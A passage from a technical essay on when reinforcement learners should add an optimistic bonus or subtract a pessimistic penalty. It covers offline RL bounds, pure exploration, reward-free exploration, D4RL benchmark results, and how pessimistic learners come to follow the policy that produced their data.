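where $K$ is the number of recorded episodes and $\beta$ is of order $dH$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ accumulates the features in the data. If every state and action has a feature of its own, the square root is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, the familiar penalty.

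When actions share features, an untried action can have a small penalty. Suppose the data contain 100 pulls of an arm with features (1, 0) and 100 of an arm with features (0, 1). The square root is then about 0.1 for both arms. It is also about 0.1 for an untried arm with features (0.6, 0.8), because the data already cover both features.

If the dataset covers the best policy well, the bound scales as $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$, so four times as many episodes halve it. Jin and colleagues also reduce $\beta$ by a factor of $\sqrt d$ by using a different part of the data for each step of the episode. Because each part is smaller, the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt H$, so splitting the data helps only when the episode is short compared with the number of features.

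They also prove that no algorithm can always avoid the loss from uncertainty along the best policy's path. For every algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a dataset on which its expected loss is at least a constant fraction of the same sum without $\beta$. The upper and lower bounds therefore match except for $\beta$ and constants, though this does not settle whether other rules perform equally well.

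### An online learner scored only on its final policy

A simpler possible explanation is that the sign depends on how the learner is scored. Theorists usually score online learners on regret and offline learners on suboptimality. On this account, a learner that collects reward over many rounds can be optimistic, while one judged on a single final policy should be pessimistic. We can test this by keeping the learner online and changing only the score.

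Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it, so regret is the right score. A company that tests face cream formulas before selling any cares only about the formula it finally sells, because testing a poor one costs no more than testing a good one. They call the loss from the final recommendation simple regret, which is suboptimality for a bandit.

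They prove that the smaller the regret an algorithm guarantees during the test, the larger its simple regret must be in some cases. The earlier example of UCB with three arms and a gap of 0.2 shows why. UCB's regret after a million rounds was at most about 1,670, and each pull of a worse arm loses at least 0.2, so the worse arms together get at most about 8,350 pulls on average. Dividing the pulls evenly would give them about 667,000. With UCB, simple regret cannot fall faster than some power of the number of rounds, whereas with even division it falls exponentially.

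This result applies to long runs. For small and moderate numbers of rounds, Bubeck and colleagues found that rules designed for low regret can recommend better arms than a rule that divides the rounds evenly among the arms. Neither finding supports pessimism in collecting the data. A learner scored only on its last choice has more reason to try unfamiliar arms, since trying bad ones does not lower its score.

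The same task in an MDP is best-policy identification. The learner collects episodes until it decides to stop, then returns a policy that must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its score is the number of episodes it needs. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, proposed an algorithm for this called BPI-UCRL. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a version that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every action:

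- It collects each episode by taking the actions with the highest upper bounds.
- It stops when the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound in the starting state differ by at most $\varepsilon$.
- It returns the policy that takes the actions with the highest lower bounds.

The returned policy is worth at least the highest lower bound, and no policy is worth more than the highest upper bound, so the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ when both bounds hold. One algorithm therefore uses both signs on the same data, adding the bonus while its choices still bring in data and subtracting it for its final choice, which brings in none. Its score is the same throughout, so the score cannot explain the change of sign.

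Choosing the final policy carefully can reduce the number of episodes the learner needs. A cruder method runs a low-regret algorithm and returns one of the policies it used, picked at random. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, calculate that the number of episodes this method needs grows with $1/\delta^2$, because the learner may draw one of a few bad policies. Their own algorithm also explores with upper bounds but chooses its final policy from the data, and the number of episodes it needs grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$. At $\delta=0.05$, $1/\delta^2$ is 400 and $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 3.

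Optimism is still not the ideal way to explore for this goal. Tirinzoni and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Wagenmaker and others that no low-regret algorithm can learn with the fewest possible episodes on every MDP. Such an algorithm keeps returning to high-reward policies, which may rarely visit a state the learner has to check.

*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) uses a variant of Thompson sampling that looks for counterexamples. In each episode, the algorithm finds the best policy under its current estimates, then samples models from a widened version of its belief distribution until it finds one in which that policy is not the best. It uses this model to direct exploration towards the states and actions that could distinguish it from the current estimates. As the permitted error $\delta$ approaches zero,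 the number of episodes matches the lower bound for the particular MDP, assuming that the MDP has a single best policy. The method adds no bonus, but it still seeks out uncertain states and actions.

### Exploring without any reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) let a learner explore an MDP without seeing rewards. The learner then receives a series of reward functions and must compute a nearly optimal policy for each without collecting more data. This setup suits engineers who adjust a reward function by trial and error and would otherwise have to repeat the data collection after every change. It requires about $S$ times as many episodes as learning for one known reward, where $S$ is the number of states.

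With no rewards to estimate, only the bonus is left. Kaufmann and colleagues give each action a score that bounds the error in its estimated value under any policy and any reward function:

$$E_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H-h,\;\;(H-h)\sqrt{\tfrac{2L}{n}}+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_b E_{h+1}(s',b)\Big\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of visits to that state and action at step $h$, and $L$ grows slowly with $n$. The learner always takes the action with the highest score, so it goes where its estimates are least reliable, and it stops when the score in the starting state falls to $\varepsilon/2$. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) applies the same idea to linear MDPs. During exploration, the learner's only reward is the uncertainty bonus that an offline learner would subtract, divided by $H$.

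Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues' learner can plan on its estimated transitions with neither a bonus nor a penalty because it explores first. Its exploration guarantees a coverage ratio of at most $2SAH$ for every policy, over all the states that any policy can reach with more than a tiny probability. Pessimism protects against gaps in a dataset, and a learner that chooses its own data can fill the important gaps before it plans.

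### Control over the data decides the sign

The remaining combination is a learner with fixed data that is scored on regret. Suppose a hospital derives a treatment rule from old records and applies it to the next 1,000 patients without revising it. Its regret is 1,000 times the rule's suboptimality. With the eleven-arm record, the expected regret would be about 1,000 for the rule with a bonus, 820 for the plain average and 26 for the rule with a penalty. Scoring on regret instead of suboptimality multiplies every rule's loss by 1,000, so the ranking stays the same.

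| | Scored on regret | Scored on the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner chooses its data** | Add a bonus, and stop trying an action once it cannot be the best | Explore more widely, by a bonus or by uncertainty alone, then choose the final policy cautiously |
| **Data are fixed** | Subtract a penalty, because regret is suboptimality times the number of rounds | Subtract a penalty |

The bonus changes sign between the rows but not along them, so its sign depends on whether the learner controls the data. How the learner is scored affects how much it explores and where. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the learner may choose which kind of case to practise on. If it were scored on regret, it could choose the same case in every round, learn the right action for that case and have low regret. The paper therefore scores the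 policy that the learner deploys after exploring.

A learner may have control in one decision and not in another, so it can move from one row to the other. An online learner in its last round is in the bottom row. A hospital that revises its rule after every hundred patients is in the top row, even if it began with only old records. The same distinction explains why Nauman and Cygan's DAC has one actor for exploring and another for the final policy.

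## Is pessimism always the best choice with fixed data?

Pessimism is not always the best choice. Its penalty for uncertainty gives a better guarantee when the data cover good actions well, but on some datasets the optimistic bonus or the plain average does better. Theorists therefore disagree more about which datasets a rule should do well on than about what each rule does.

### Three rules with the same worst case

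In the eleven-arm record, the penalty did well because the best arm was the one with 100 samples. If we swap the counts, so that the best arm has one sample and each of the ten bad arms has 100, LCB with the same penalty of $2/\sqrt n$ picks a bad arm about 83% of the time. This is because it picks the best arm only if that arm's single reward exceeds about 1.95. The plain average picks a bad arm about 20% of the time and UCB about 0.4%.

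Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, treat all three rules as one family, which picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In this family of rules, a positive $\alpha$ gives UCB, a negative one gives LCB, and zero gives the plain average. For a fixed set of sample counts, each rule can be judged by its largest expected loss over all bandits. No rule can make this loss smaller than a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the count of the least-sampled arm. Every rule in the family is within a logarithmic factor of that limit, as long as the magnitude of $\alpha$ is no larger than an ordinary confidence interval requires. As with option C in the three-option record, a learner cannot tell from the data whether the least-sampled arm is good or bad, so every rule does badly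 in one of the two cases.

Theorists have a finer standard for online bandits. The 1985 result of Lai and Robbins gives the lowest possible regret on each bandit, and some algorithms reach it on all of them. Xiao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this with fixed data. They take a pair of two-armed bandits that are identical except that the first arm is better in one and the second arm is better in the other. A rule that favours the first arm does extremely well on one bandit and poorly on the other. On at least one of the two, any rule loses many times as much as a rule that favours the better arm, and this ratio grows without limit as the dataset grows.

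A preference for LCB therefore needs a reason to care more about some bandits than about others. One reason is that datasets that suit LCB are more common. LCB needs only one good arm to be well sampled, while UCB needs every worse arm to be. If a random half of ten arms have unlimited data and the rest have one sample each, LCB has a smaller loss bound than UCB in at least 99.6% of cases, though with two arms the figure is only 50%. In simulations, LCB was also the best of the three rules on a larger share of random problems as the number of arms increased.

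### Weighting each problem by its difficulty

The other reason is a criterion that grades a rule more leniently on hard problems. Suppose someone tells the learner which arm is best and asks only for its average reward. This is easy if the arm has 100 samples and hard if it has one. Xiao and colleagues use the expected error of a good estimate as the problem's difficulty and divide the rule's loss by it. If the estimate is simply the arm's recorded average, the expected error is about 0.08 with 100 samples and 0.80 with one. On the two eleven-arm records this gives:

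| Rule | Loss, best arm sampled 100 times | Loss ÷ 0.08 | Loss, best arm sampled once | Loss ÷ 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCB | 0.026 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Plain average | 0.82 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| UCB | 1.00 | 12.5 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

LCB never loses much more than the difficulty of the problem, while each of the other two rules loses at least ten times as much on one record. Xiao and colleagues prove that the ratio of LCB's loss to the difficulty is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the sample size. The ratios for the other two rules have no such limit.

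The criterion is lenient toward a learner that misses an arm the data barely cover. That suits a hospital that wants to choose well whenever its records support a good choice, but not one that suspects its doctors have neglected the best treatment. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as a characterization of pessimism, and it does not contradict their proof that no rule is best on every problem.

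### Why the plain average needs data about every policy

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, had already argued for pessimism from what a guarantee requires of the data. For a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value, the loss is at most the sum of two terms:

- The first adds a policy's true shortfall to the amount by which the learner underrates it, and takes the smallest such total over all policies. One good policy with a fair estimate is enough to make it small.
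- The second is the largest overestimate of any policy. It is small only if the learner overrates no policy by much.

With 10 states and 3 actions there are 59,049 policies that always take the same action in the same state, and the second term covers all of them. Unlimited data from a nearly optimal policy would not make that term small, because those data provide little information about the other policies. Buckman and colleagues argue that in real tasks, most policies are usually bad and most have little data, so the policy the learner overrates most is probably a bad one.

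Let $u(\pi)$ be the uncertainty in the value of policy $\pi$, and let the learner subtract $\alpha$ times that uncertainty, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The bound becomes

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\Big\{V^{\pi^{*}}-V^{\pi}+(1+\alpha)\,u(\pi)\Big\}+(1-\alpha)\max_{\pi}u(\pi)$$

The full penalty, $\alpha=1$, removes the second term but doubles the weight on the good policy's own uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues note that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the two extremes.

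Buckman and colleagues tested the argument on a small gridworld and four MinAtar games (simplified Atari games), using data from policies that ranged from nearly optimal to random. On the games, the learner without a penalty did well on random data and badly on nearly optimal data. The pessimistic learner matched the policy that collected the data when that policy was nearly optimal, and improved somewhat on more random ones. On Freeway, however, it barely beat imitation of the data, while the learner without a penalty was nearly optimal at intermediate levels of randomness. They had no usable measure of uncertainty for the neural networks, so they penalized any departure from the policy that collected the data. This penalty does not shrink as data accumulate, so the learner may never reach the best policy.

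### When the data cover the best policy

The two arguments differ in the datasets they allow. Xiao and colleagues' worst case includes records that barely contain the best arm. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, limit how poor the coverage can be. Their single-policy concentrability coefficient, $C^{*}$, is the coverage ratio from the first section calculated for the best policy alone:

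$$C^{*}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^{*}(s,a)$ is the share of time the best policy spends on a state and action, with later steps weighted less, and $\mu(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the data. In a bandit, $C^{*}$ is one divided by the best arm's share of the samples, so it is 1.1 for the original eleven-arm record and 1,001 for the swapped one.

Once $C^{*}$ is bounded, LCB has a better worst case than the plain average. For any loss below 0.3 and any dataset of at least 500 samples, there is a two-armed bandit on which the plain average loses at least that much. LCB's loss on the same bandit shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. The general rates, without constants, logarithms and factors for the length of the task, are:

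| Problem | LCB, nearly expert data ($C^{*}$ close to 1) | LCB, mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | $\sqrt{1/N}$ | $\sqrt{C^{*}/N}$ |
| Contextual bandit with $S\ge2$ states | $S/N$ | $\sqrt{S(C^{*}-1)/N}$ |
| MDP with $S$ states | $S/N$ | $\sqrt{SC^{*}/N}$ |

A contextual bandit has several states, but the action does not affect which state comes next. With 10 states and 10,000 samples, the contextual bandit formulas give a loss of about 0.001 on expert data and 0.03 at $C^{*}=2$. The $S/N$ term comes from states where the best action never appears in the data. No algorithm can improve on these rates for contextual bandits by more than logarithmic factors, and LCB achieves them without knowing $C^{*}$. For MDPs, the upper and lower bounds agree at both ends of the range but not in between. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that this gap comes from their proof and not from the algorithm.

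In a bandit with nearly expert data, however, LCB is far from the best rule. Suppose 80% of the samples are of the best arm, so that $C^{*}=1.25$. A learner can ignore the rewards and pick the arm that appears most often. With 100 samples, it picks the wrong arm with probability at most about $2\times10^{-10}$, whereas the bound for LCB is of order 0.1. LCB can go wrong because it still uses the rewards, which are noisy.

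As the penalty grows, LCB turns into the rule that picks the most-sampled arm, so a very large penalty gives the fast rate when $C^{*}=1.5$. But when $C^{*}=6$, the best arm may have only a sixth of the samples, and a large penalty then makes the learner choose a worse arm with more samples. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty size gives the best rate in both cases.

The exception holds only when there is a single state and the best arm makes up more than half of the samples. In a contextual bandit with $C^{*}=1.25$, the records of suboptimal actions may be concentrated in one state and outnumber the records of the best action there. Taking the most common action in each state can then lose 0.25 or more, however large the dataset.

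### Smaller penalties

$C^{*}$ depends on the worst-covered state and action, although the data may cover the rest of the best policy's path much better. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, replace it with a sum along the whole path. With $n$ recorded episodes, the loss is at most about

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}d_h^{*}(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_h+V^{*}_{h+1})}{n\,d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}}$$

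where $d_h^{*}$ and $d_h^{\mu}$ are the probabilities that the best policy and the behavior policy reach that state and action at step $h$. The variance measures how much the reward and the value of the next state vary by chance. As in UCBVI's refined bonus, the learner estimates it from the data, so the penalty is small where outcomes are predictable. Compared with a penalty proportional to $H/\sqrt n$, this reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of $H$, or 20 for a task of 20 steps. If the transitions and rewards involve no chance, the loss shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

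Yin and Wang also prove a nearly matching lower bound for each individual problem. This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' result because the two papers use different standards. Yin and Wang compare a learner with the best possible performance when it must also handle a similar problem that is hard to distinguish using the data, whereas Xiao and colleagues compare it with a rule whose bias happens to suit the problem.

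More recently, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how pessimistic an estimate has to be. They require that the chance of overestimating a policy's long-run average reward fall exponentially, at a chosen rate, as the record grows. Their estimate is the policy's lowest average reward under any transition probabilities that fit the record closely enough. They prove that, for long records, any less pessimistic estimate fails the requirement. The result holds even for a single unbroken record from an unknown behavior policy. Computing the estimate exactly is hard, and the running time of their approximate method grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. The requirement also favors caution, since it limits overestimates but not missed opportunities.

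### How deep methods build the penalty

Researchers have found several substitutes for visit counts when neural networks estimate the values:

- **Lowered values.** Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the critic's training that pushes down the values of actions outside the data.
- **Penalized models.** MOPO trains several neural networks to predict the next state, then lets the learner practise in this simulated world. It subtracts an estimate of the model's error from each simulated reward. MOReL ends the simulated episode with a large negative reward when the networks disagree too much.
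- **Disagreement among critics.** PBRL trains several critics and lowers the value of an action when their estimates differ.
- **Anti-exploration.** The learner subtracts the novelty bonus that an online learner would add.

*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares several of these methods on D4RL, a benchmark with recorded data from simulated robots. A score of 0 means performance equal to random actions, and 100 means performance equal to an expert. The table averages the scores over three robots. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "replay" data from all of that policy's training up to that point, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of partly trained and expert policies. RAMBO trains its model adversarially, to make the learner's policy do badly, and ORPO is the paper's own method.

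| Method (year) | Random data | Medium | Replay | Medium-expert | All twelve datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL (2020) | 14.8 | 71.2 | 76.5 | 80.7 | 60.8 |
| MOPO (2020) | 18.0 | 36.2 | 81.1 | 68.0 | 50.8 |
| MOReL (2020) | 38.8 | 51.8 | 61.2 | 85.9 | 59.4 |
| PBRL (2022) | 15.3 | 74.3 | 70.5 | 104.4 | 66.1 |
| RAMBO (2022) | 24.4 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 68.9 |
| ORPO (2024) | 20.3 | 53.1 | 89.5 | 107.1 | 67.5 |

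The best method depends on the data, much as it did in the bandit results. Small differences in score mean little, because Zhai and colleagues ran some methods themselves and copied other scores from earlier papers.

### Optimism inside a learned model

MOPO's penalty has a drawback that ORPO tries to remove. A learner that practises under a penalty stays near the recorded data, so it never tries places where the model may still predict well. ORPO separates practice from the final choice:

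1. It trains one policy in the learned model with a bonus for uncertainty, so this policy seeks out unfamiliar states and actions.
2. It relabels everything that this policy did in the model, replacing the bonus with MOPO's penalty.
3. It trains a second policy on the relabeled data, on the real data and on its own practice under the penalty. This is the policy that it returns.

On the twelve D4RL datasets, ORPO beat MOPO on eleven and raised the average score from 50.8 to 67.5. ORPO also trains its final policy with a different algorithm from MOPO's, but Zhai and colleagues report that the optimistic practice still helped when they gave MOPO the same algorithm. The clearest gain came on a task where a simulated cheetah had to learn to jump, using records of random movement, with a penalty for unhealthy postures. MOPO's average return on this task was about −1,900 and ORPO's was about 4,900.

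Optimism did not help in choosing the final policy. When Zhai and colleagues kept the bonus throughout, their policy earned more reward than MOPO's in the learned model but did only about as well in the real environment. Practising in a model lets the learner choose its simulated data but does not correct the model's errors, so the final policy still needs a penalty.

The bonus also seems to matter less than removing the penalty during practice. On one dataset of a walking robot, where the final policy's penalty had a weight of 2.48, ORPO scored 91.8 when the practising policy had a bonus with weight 0.01, and 91.3 when it had a penalty of the same weight instead. With a bonus of weight 1, the score fell to 8.6. ORPO did worse than MOPO on random data from a hopping robot (9.2 against 31.7), perhaps because unfamiliar actions often end that robot's episode and so produce little useful practice.

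## In what sense does a pessimistic learner defer to whoever produced its data?

A pessimistic learner penalizes an action more heavily the less often it appears in the data. It therefore tends to favor actions that the behavior policy, which produced the data, took often, although its algorithm includes no instruction to copy that policy. This resembles deference to an experienced colleague, but it comes from the penalties and weakens as the data grow.

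### How strongly the counts pull

Suppose a hospital's records contain 200 visits by patients in the same state, and the doctors took action 1 in 190 of them and action 2 in 10. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt n$, the learner subtracts 0.073 from the average reward of action 1 and 0.316 from that of action 2. It chooses action 2 only if that action's average is at least 0.24 higher. If the doctors had taken each action 100 times, the penalties would be equal and the learner would choose the action with the higher average.

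Suppose the doctors keep their habits and the records grow to 20,000 visits, 19,000 with action 1 and 1,000 with action 2. The penalties shrink to 0.007 and 0.032, so action 2 needs a lead of only 0.024 to be chosen. The doctors still take action 1 in 95% of visits, but their preference now has a tenth of its earlier effect. Their preference affects the learner only by determining how much evidence it has about each action.

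A heavier penalty makes the learner defer more. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner multiplies its penalty by 4.2, action 2 would need a lead of more than 1 in the smaller record, so the learner always takes action 1. This is the most-sampled-arm rule that Rashidinejad and colleagues derive from LCB with a very large penalty. But for any fixed weight, the required lead shrinks toward zero as the data grows. After 20,000 visits, the heavier penalty requires a lead of only 0.10.

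### Staying close to the behavior policy on purpose

Some offline methods penalize the learner for departing from the behavior policy, however much it knows about the alternatives. A common measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behavior policy. The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same, and infinite if $\pi$ ever takes an action that $\pi_b$ never takes.

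Suppose that the learner maximizes its average reward minus $\lambda$ times this divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution, which in the two-action state makes the probability of each action proportional to $\pi_b(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated reward. Since the doctors favored action 1 by 19 to 1, the learner takes action 2 half the time only when its lead reaches $\lambda\ln 19$. With $\lambda=0.1$ that is 0.29, whatever the size of the record:

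| Visits in the record | Lead at which LCB switches to action 2 | Lead at which the KL learner takes action 2 half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 0.024 | 0.29 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0024 | 0.29 |

If action 2 is truly better by 0.1, the KL learner takes it in only about 12.5% of visits and loses about 0.09 per visit, even with unlimited data. LCB switches to action 2 once it has enough data, and then loses nothing. The KL penalty fades only if an engineer lowers $\lambda$ as data accumulate.

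Behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, can serve the same purpose. TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu published in 2021, adds a cloning term to the TD3 algorithm. The actor is still trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, but with a penalty proportional to the squared distance between its action and the recorded one. This requires no measure of uncertainty, which is an advantage with neural networks. However, Cheng, Xie and colleagues point out in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that this kind of penalty does not depend on the rewards, and so often makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be.

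### Pessimism about the gain over the behavior policy

LCB can also switch away from a behavior policy that was doing better. Suppose that in the 200-visit record action 1 averages 0.60 and action 2 averages 0.85. The lower ends of their intervals are 0.527 and 0.534, so LCB picks action 2. But the true averages could be 0.67 and 0.54, in which case the switch would lose about 0.12 a visit compared with the doctors' mixture of the two actions.

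Relative pessimism avoids this by judging a policy on its worst-case gain over the behavior policy. In the example, switching entirely to action 2 has a worst-case gain of $0.95\times(0.534-0.673)$, or about −0.13, while keeping the doctors' mixture has a gain of zero. The learner keeps the mixture until the two intervals no longer overlap, which requires action 2 to lead by 0.39. Likewise, it keeps taking action 2 in 5% of visits until action 1 leads by 0.39. With 100 times the data, the required lead falls to 0.039.

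Sentenac and colleagues credit the name to Xie and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that such a learner does as well as a baseline policy and, if the data cover that baseline, as well as the best policy they cover. Cheng and colleagues' method, ATAC, turns the idea into a contest between an actor and a critic:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathcal L(\pi,f^{\pi}),\qquad f^{\pi}=\arg\min_f\big\{\mathcal L(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f)\big\},\qquad \mathcal L(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]$$

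Here $f$ is the critic's estimate of action values, and $\mathcal L$ is the amount by which it rates the policy's actions above the recorded ones. The term $\mathcal E$ measures how badly $f$ conflicts with the recorded rewards and transitions. For each policy, the critic looks for estimates that fit the data reasonably well and make the policy look as bad as possible beside the behavior policy. The guarantee follows in three steps:

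1. The policy's true action values fit the data perfectly, so the critic could always choose them. Its chosen estimate of the gain is therefore never above the true gain, apart from a constant factor.
2. If the policy is the behavior policy itself, the estimated gain is zero for every critic.
3. The actor could always choose the behavior policy, so its best worst-case gain is at least zero, and its true gain is too.

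The argument holds for every $\beta\ge0$, provided that the actor's network can represent the behavior policy and the critic's network can represent the true values. With $\beta=0$ the critic may ignore the rewards, and ATAC becomes an imitation method. A larger $\beta$ makes the learner rely more on the recorded rewards. With finite data, the guarantee holds as long as $\beta$ grows more slowly than the number of samples.

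Cheng and colleagues compared ATAC with a version that minimizes the policy's estimated value instead of its gain. The table averages their median scores over three simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark:

| Data | Behavior policy | Pessimism about value | Pessimism about gain (ATAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| Medium | 48.9 | 73.7 | 76.2 |
| Replay | 18.9 | 79.7 | 81.0 |
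| Medium-expert | 70.5 | 63.7 | 107.0 |

The difference is small except on the medium-expert data, where half the data comes from a policy worth copying. There, the version without the comparison scored below the average of its own data. These scores depend on choosing $\beta$ for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, which a true offline learner cannot do. But on one hopper dataset, ATAC beat the behavior policy for every $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10.

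The guarantee failed on recordings of people controlling a simulated hand. On one such task the recorded behavior scored 207.8, ATAC 53.1 and cloning 34.4. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their networks could not represent what the people did, which would violate the condition in the third step.

### When rewards beat imitation

If the behavior policy is good, a learner could ignore the rewards and simply copy it. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two approaches for tasks in which the total reward of an episode is at most 1, such as succeeding or failing once. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bounds on the loss are

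$$\text{imitation: }\;\frac{(C^{*}-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{pessimistic offline learning: }\;\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}SH}{N}}+\frac{C^{*}SH}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the effective length of the task, $N$ the number of samples and $C^{*}$ the coverage ratio for the best policy, which is 1 for perfect expert data. With 10 states and a length of 20 the formulas give:

| $C^{*}$ | Imitation, 10,000 samples | Offline learning, 10,000 samples | Imitation, 1,000,000 samples | Offline learning, 1,000,000 samples |
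|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 1.1 | 1 (the maximum) | 0.17 | 1 (the maximum) | 0.015 |

The imitation bound contains a term that does not depend on $N$, because a learner that copies a flawed expert copies the flaws however many examples it has. With perfect expert data, no offline learner can do better than copying in the worst case, because all the loss from copying comes from states missing from the data, where no offline learner has better information. These are bounds, so the loss on a particular task can be far smaller.

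Kumar and colleagues also argue that offline learning can beat cloning on expert data if rewards are sparse, or if there are only a few critical states where the learner has to act as the expert did. Their experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games supported this, and on long tasks offline learning from noisy data could beat cloning from expert data. It did so only after careful tuning, which may be why earlier comparisons disagreed. Offline learning can also join the good part of one recorded episode to the good part of another, which copying whole episodes cannot do.

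### Good behavior from wrong rewards

If pessimism makes a learner follow its data, it might behave well even when the recorded rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained five offline methods, about 16,000 agents in all, and scored the resulting policies with the true reward. For ATAC on the hopping robot they found:

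| Data | Behavior policy | Cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

On the medium data, a learner trained to earn as little as possible scored more than twice as high as the behavior policy. Shin, Dragan and Brown had already noticed that offline methods can do well with zero or random rewards, and suggested that on expert data the methods were imitating. Imitation cannot explain this result, because the learned policies did much better than both the behavior policy and a clone of it.

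Li and colleagues explain this by the penalty combined with how the data were recorded. An episode of the hopping task ends when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing about what happens after a fall. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything outside its data, so it prefers policies that stay within the data for as long as possible. In this task that means staying upright, and the episodes in which the robot stayed upright longest also had the highest scores. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, while ATAC's policy trained on zero rewards lasted almost the full 1,000. A clone considers only one action at a time, so copying familiar actions can lead it to fall.

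They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the data in the long run. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the reward hardly matters. The replay data come from many different policies, so a learner can stay within them in several ways, and the true reward helps it choose among them. For a simulated cheetah whose episodes all last 1,000 steps, staying within the data doesn't indicate how good a policy is, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the data or a policy cloned from them. Results also depend on the learning method. On the hopper's replay data, CQL scored 79.7 with the true reward and 1.9 when every reward was zero.

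Two details of the experiment limit what a practitioner can conclude from it. When using wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the final transition of each episode in which the robot fell, because the data would otherwise have included falling. They also tried up to four degrees of pessimism for each dataset and reward and kept the one with the best true score in test runs, which someone without a true reward to test against could not do.

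The same effect lets people shape a policy by removing data. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe transition from 16 datasets for simulated vehicles and robots, and ran ATAC on the rest without any safety term. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, and the best specialized method for each task did so on seven. But on four tasks about driving in circles, ATAC's violations were about three to six times the limit.

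### Where the likeness to a mentor ends

A mentor can assess a situation that nobody has recorded. In a state missing from the data, every action has the same maximum penalty, so a learner that relies on visit counts has no reason to prefer one over another. In the hospital example, the records give no guidance on the first patient with a new disease, but a doctor could at least examine them.

The behavior policy may also be poor. The doctors may have taken action 1 in 190 visits because the hospital had it in stock, and the count would be the same whether their reason was good or bad. Jin and colleagues' theorem about pessimistic value iteration holds even if an adversary chose the recorded actions, so its guarantee doesn't depend on anybody's competence or goodwill. Li and colleagues warn that a learner can take over social biases from its data in the same way, and that new reward labels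 may not correct them, since the learner still avoids whatever the data lack.

Finally, the people who produced the data were not giving advice. The ten patients who received action 2 may have been emergencies, which the records would not show. A doctor who is asked for advice can explain this or decline to recommend anything. A learner with only the records cannot tell whether the ten rewards would apply to the next patient.

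### Close to the imitator, far from the person

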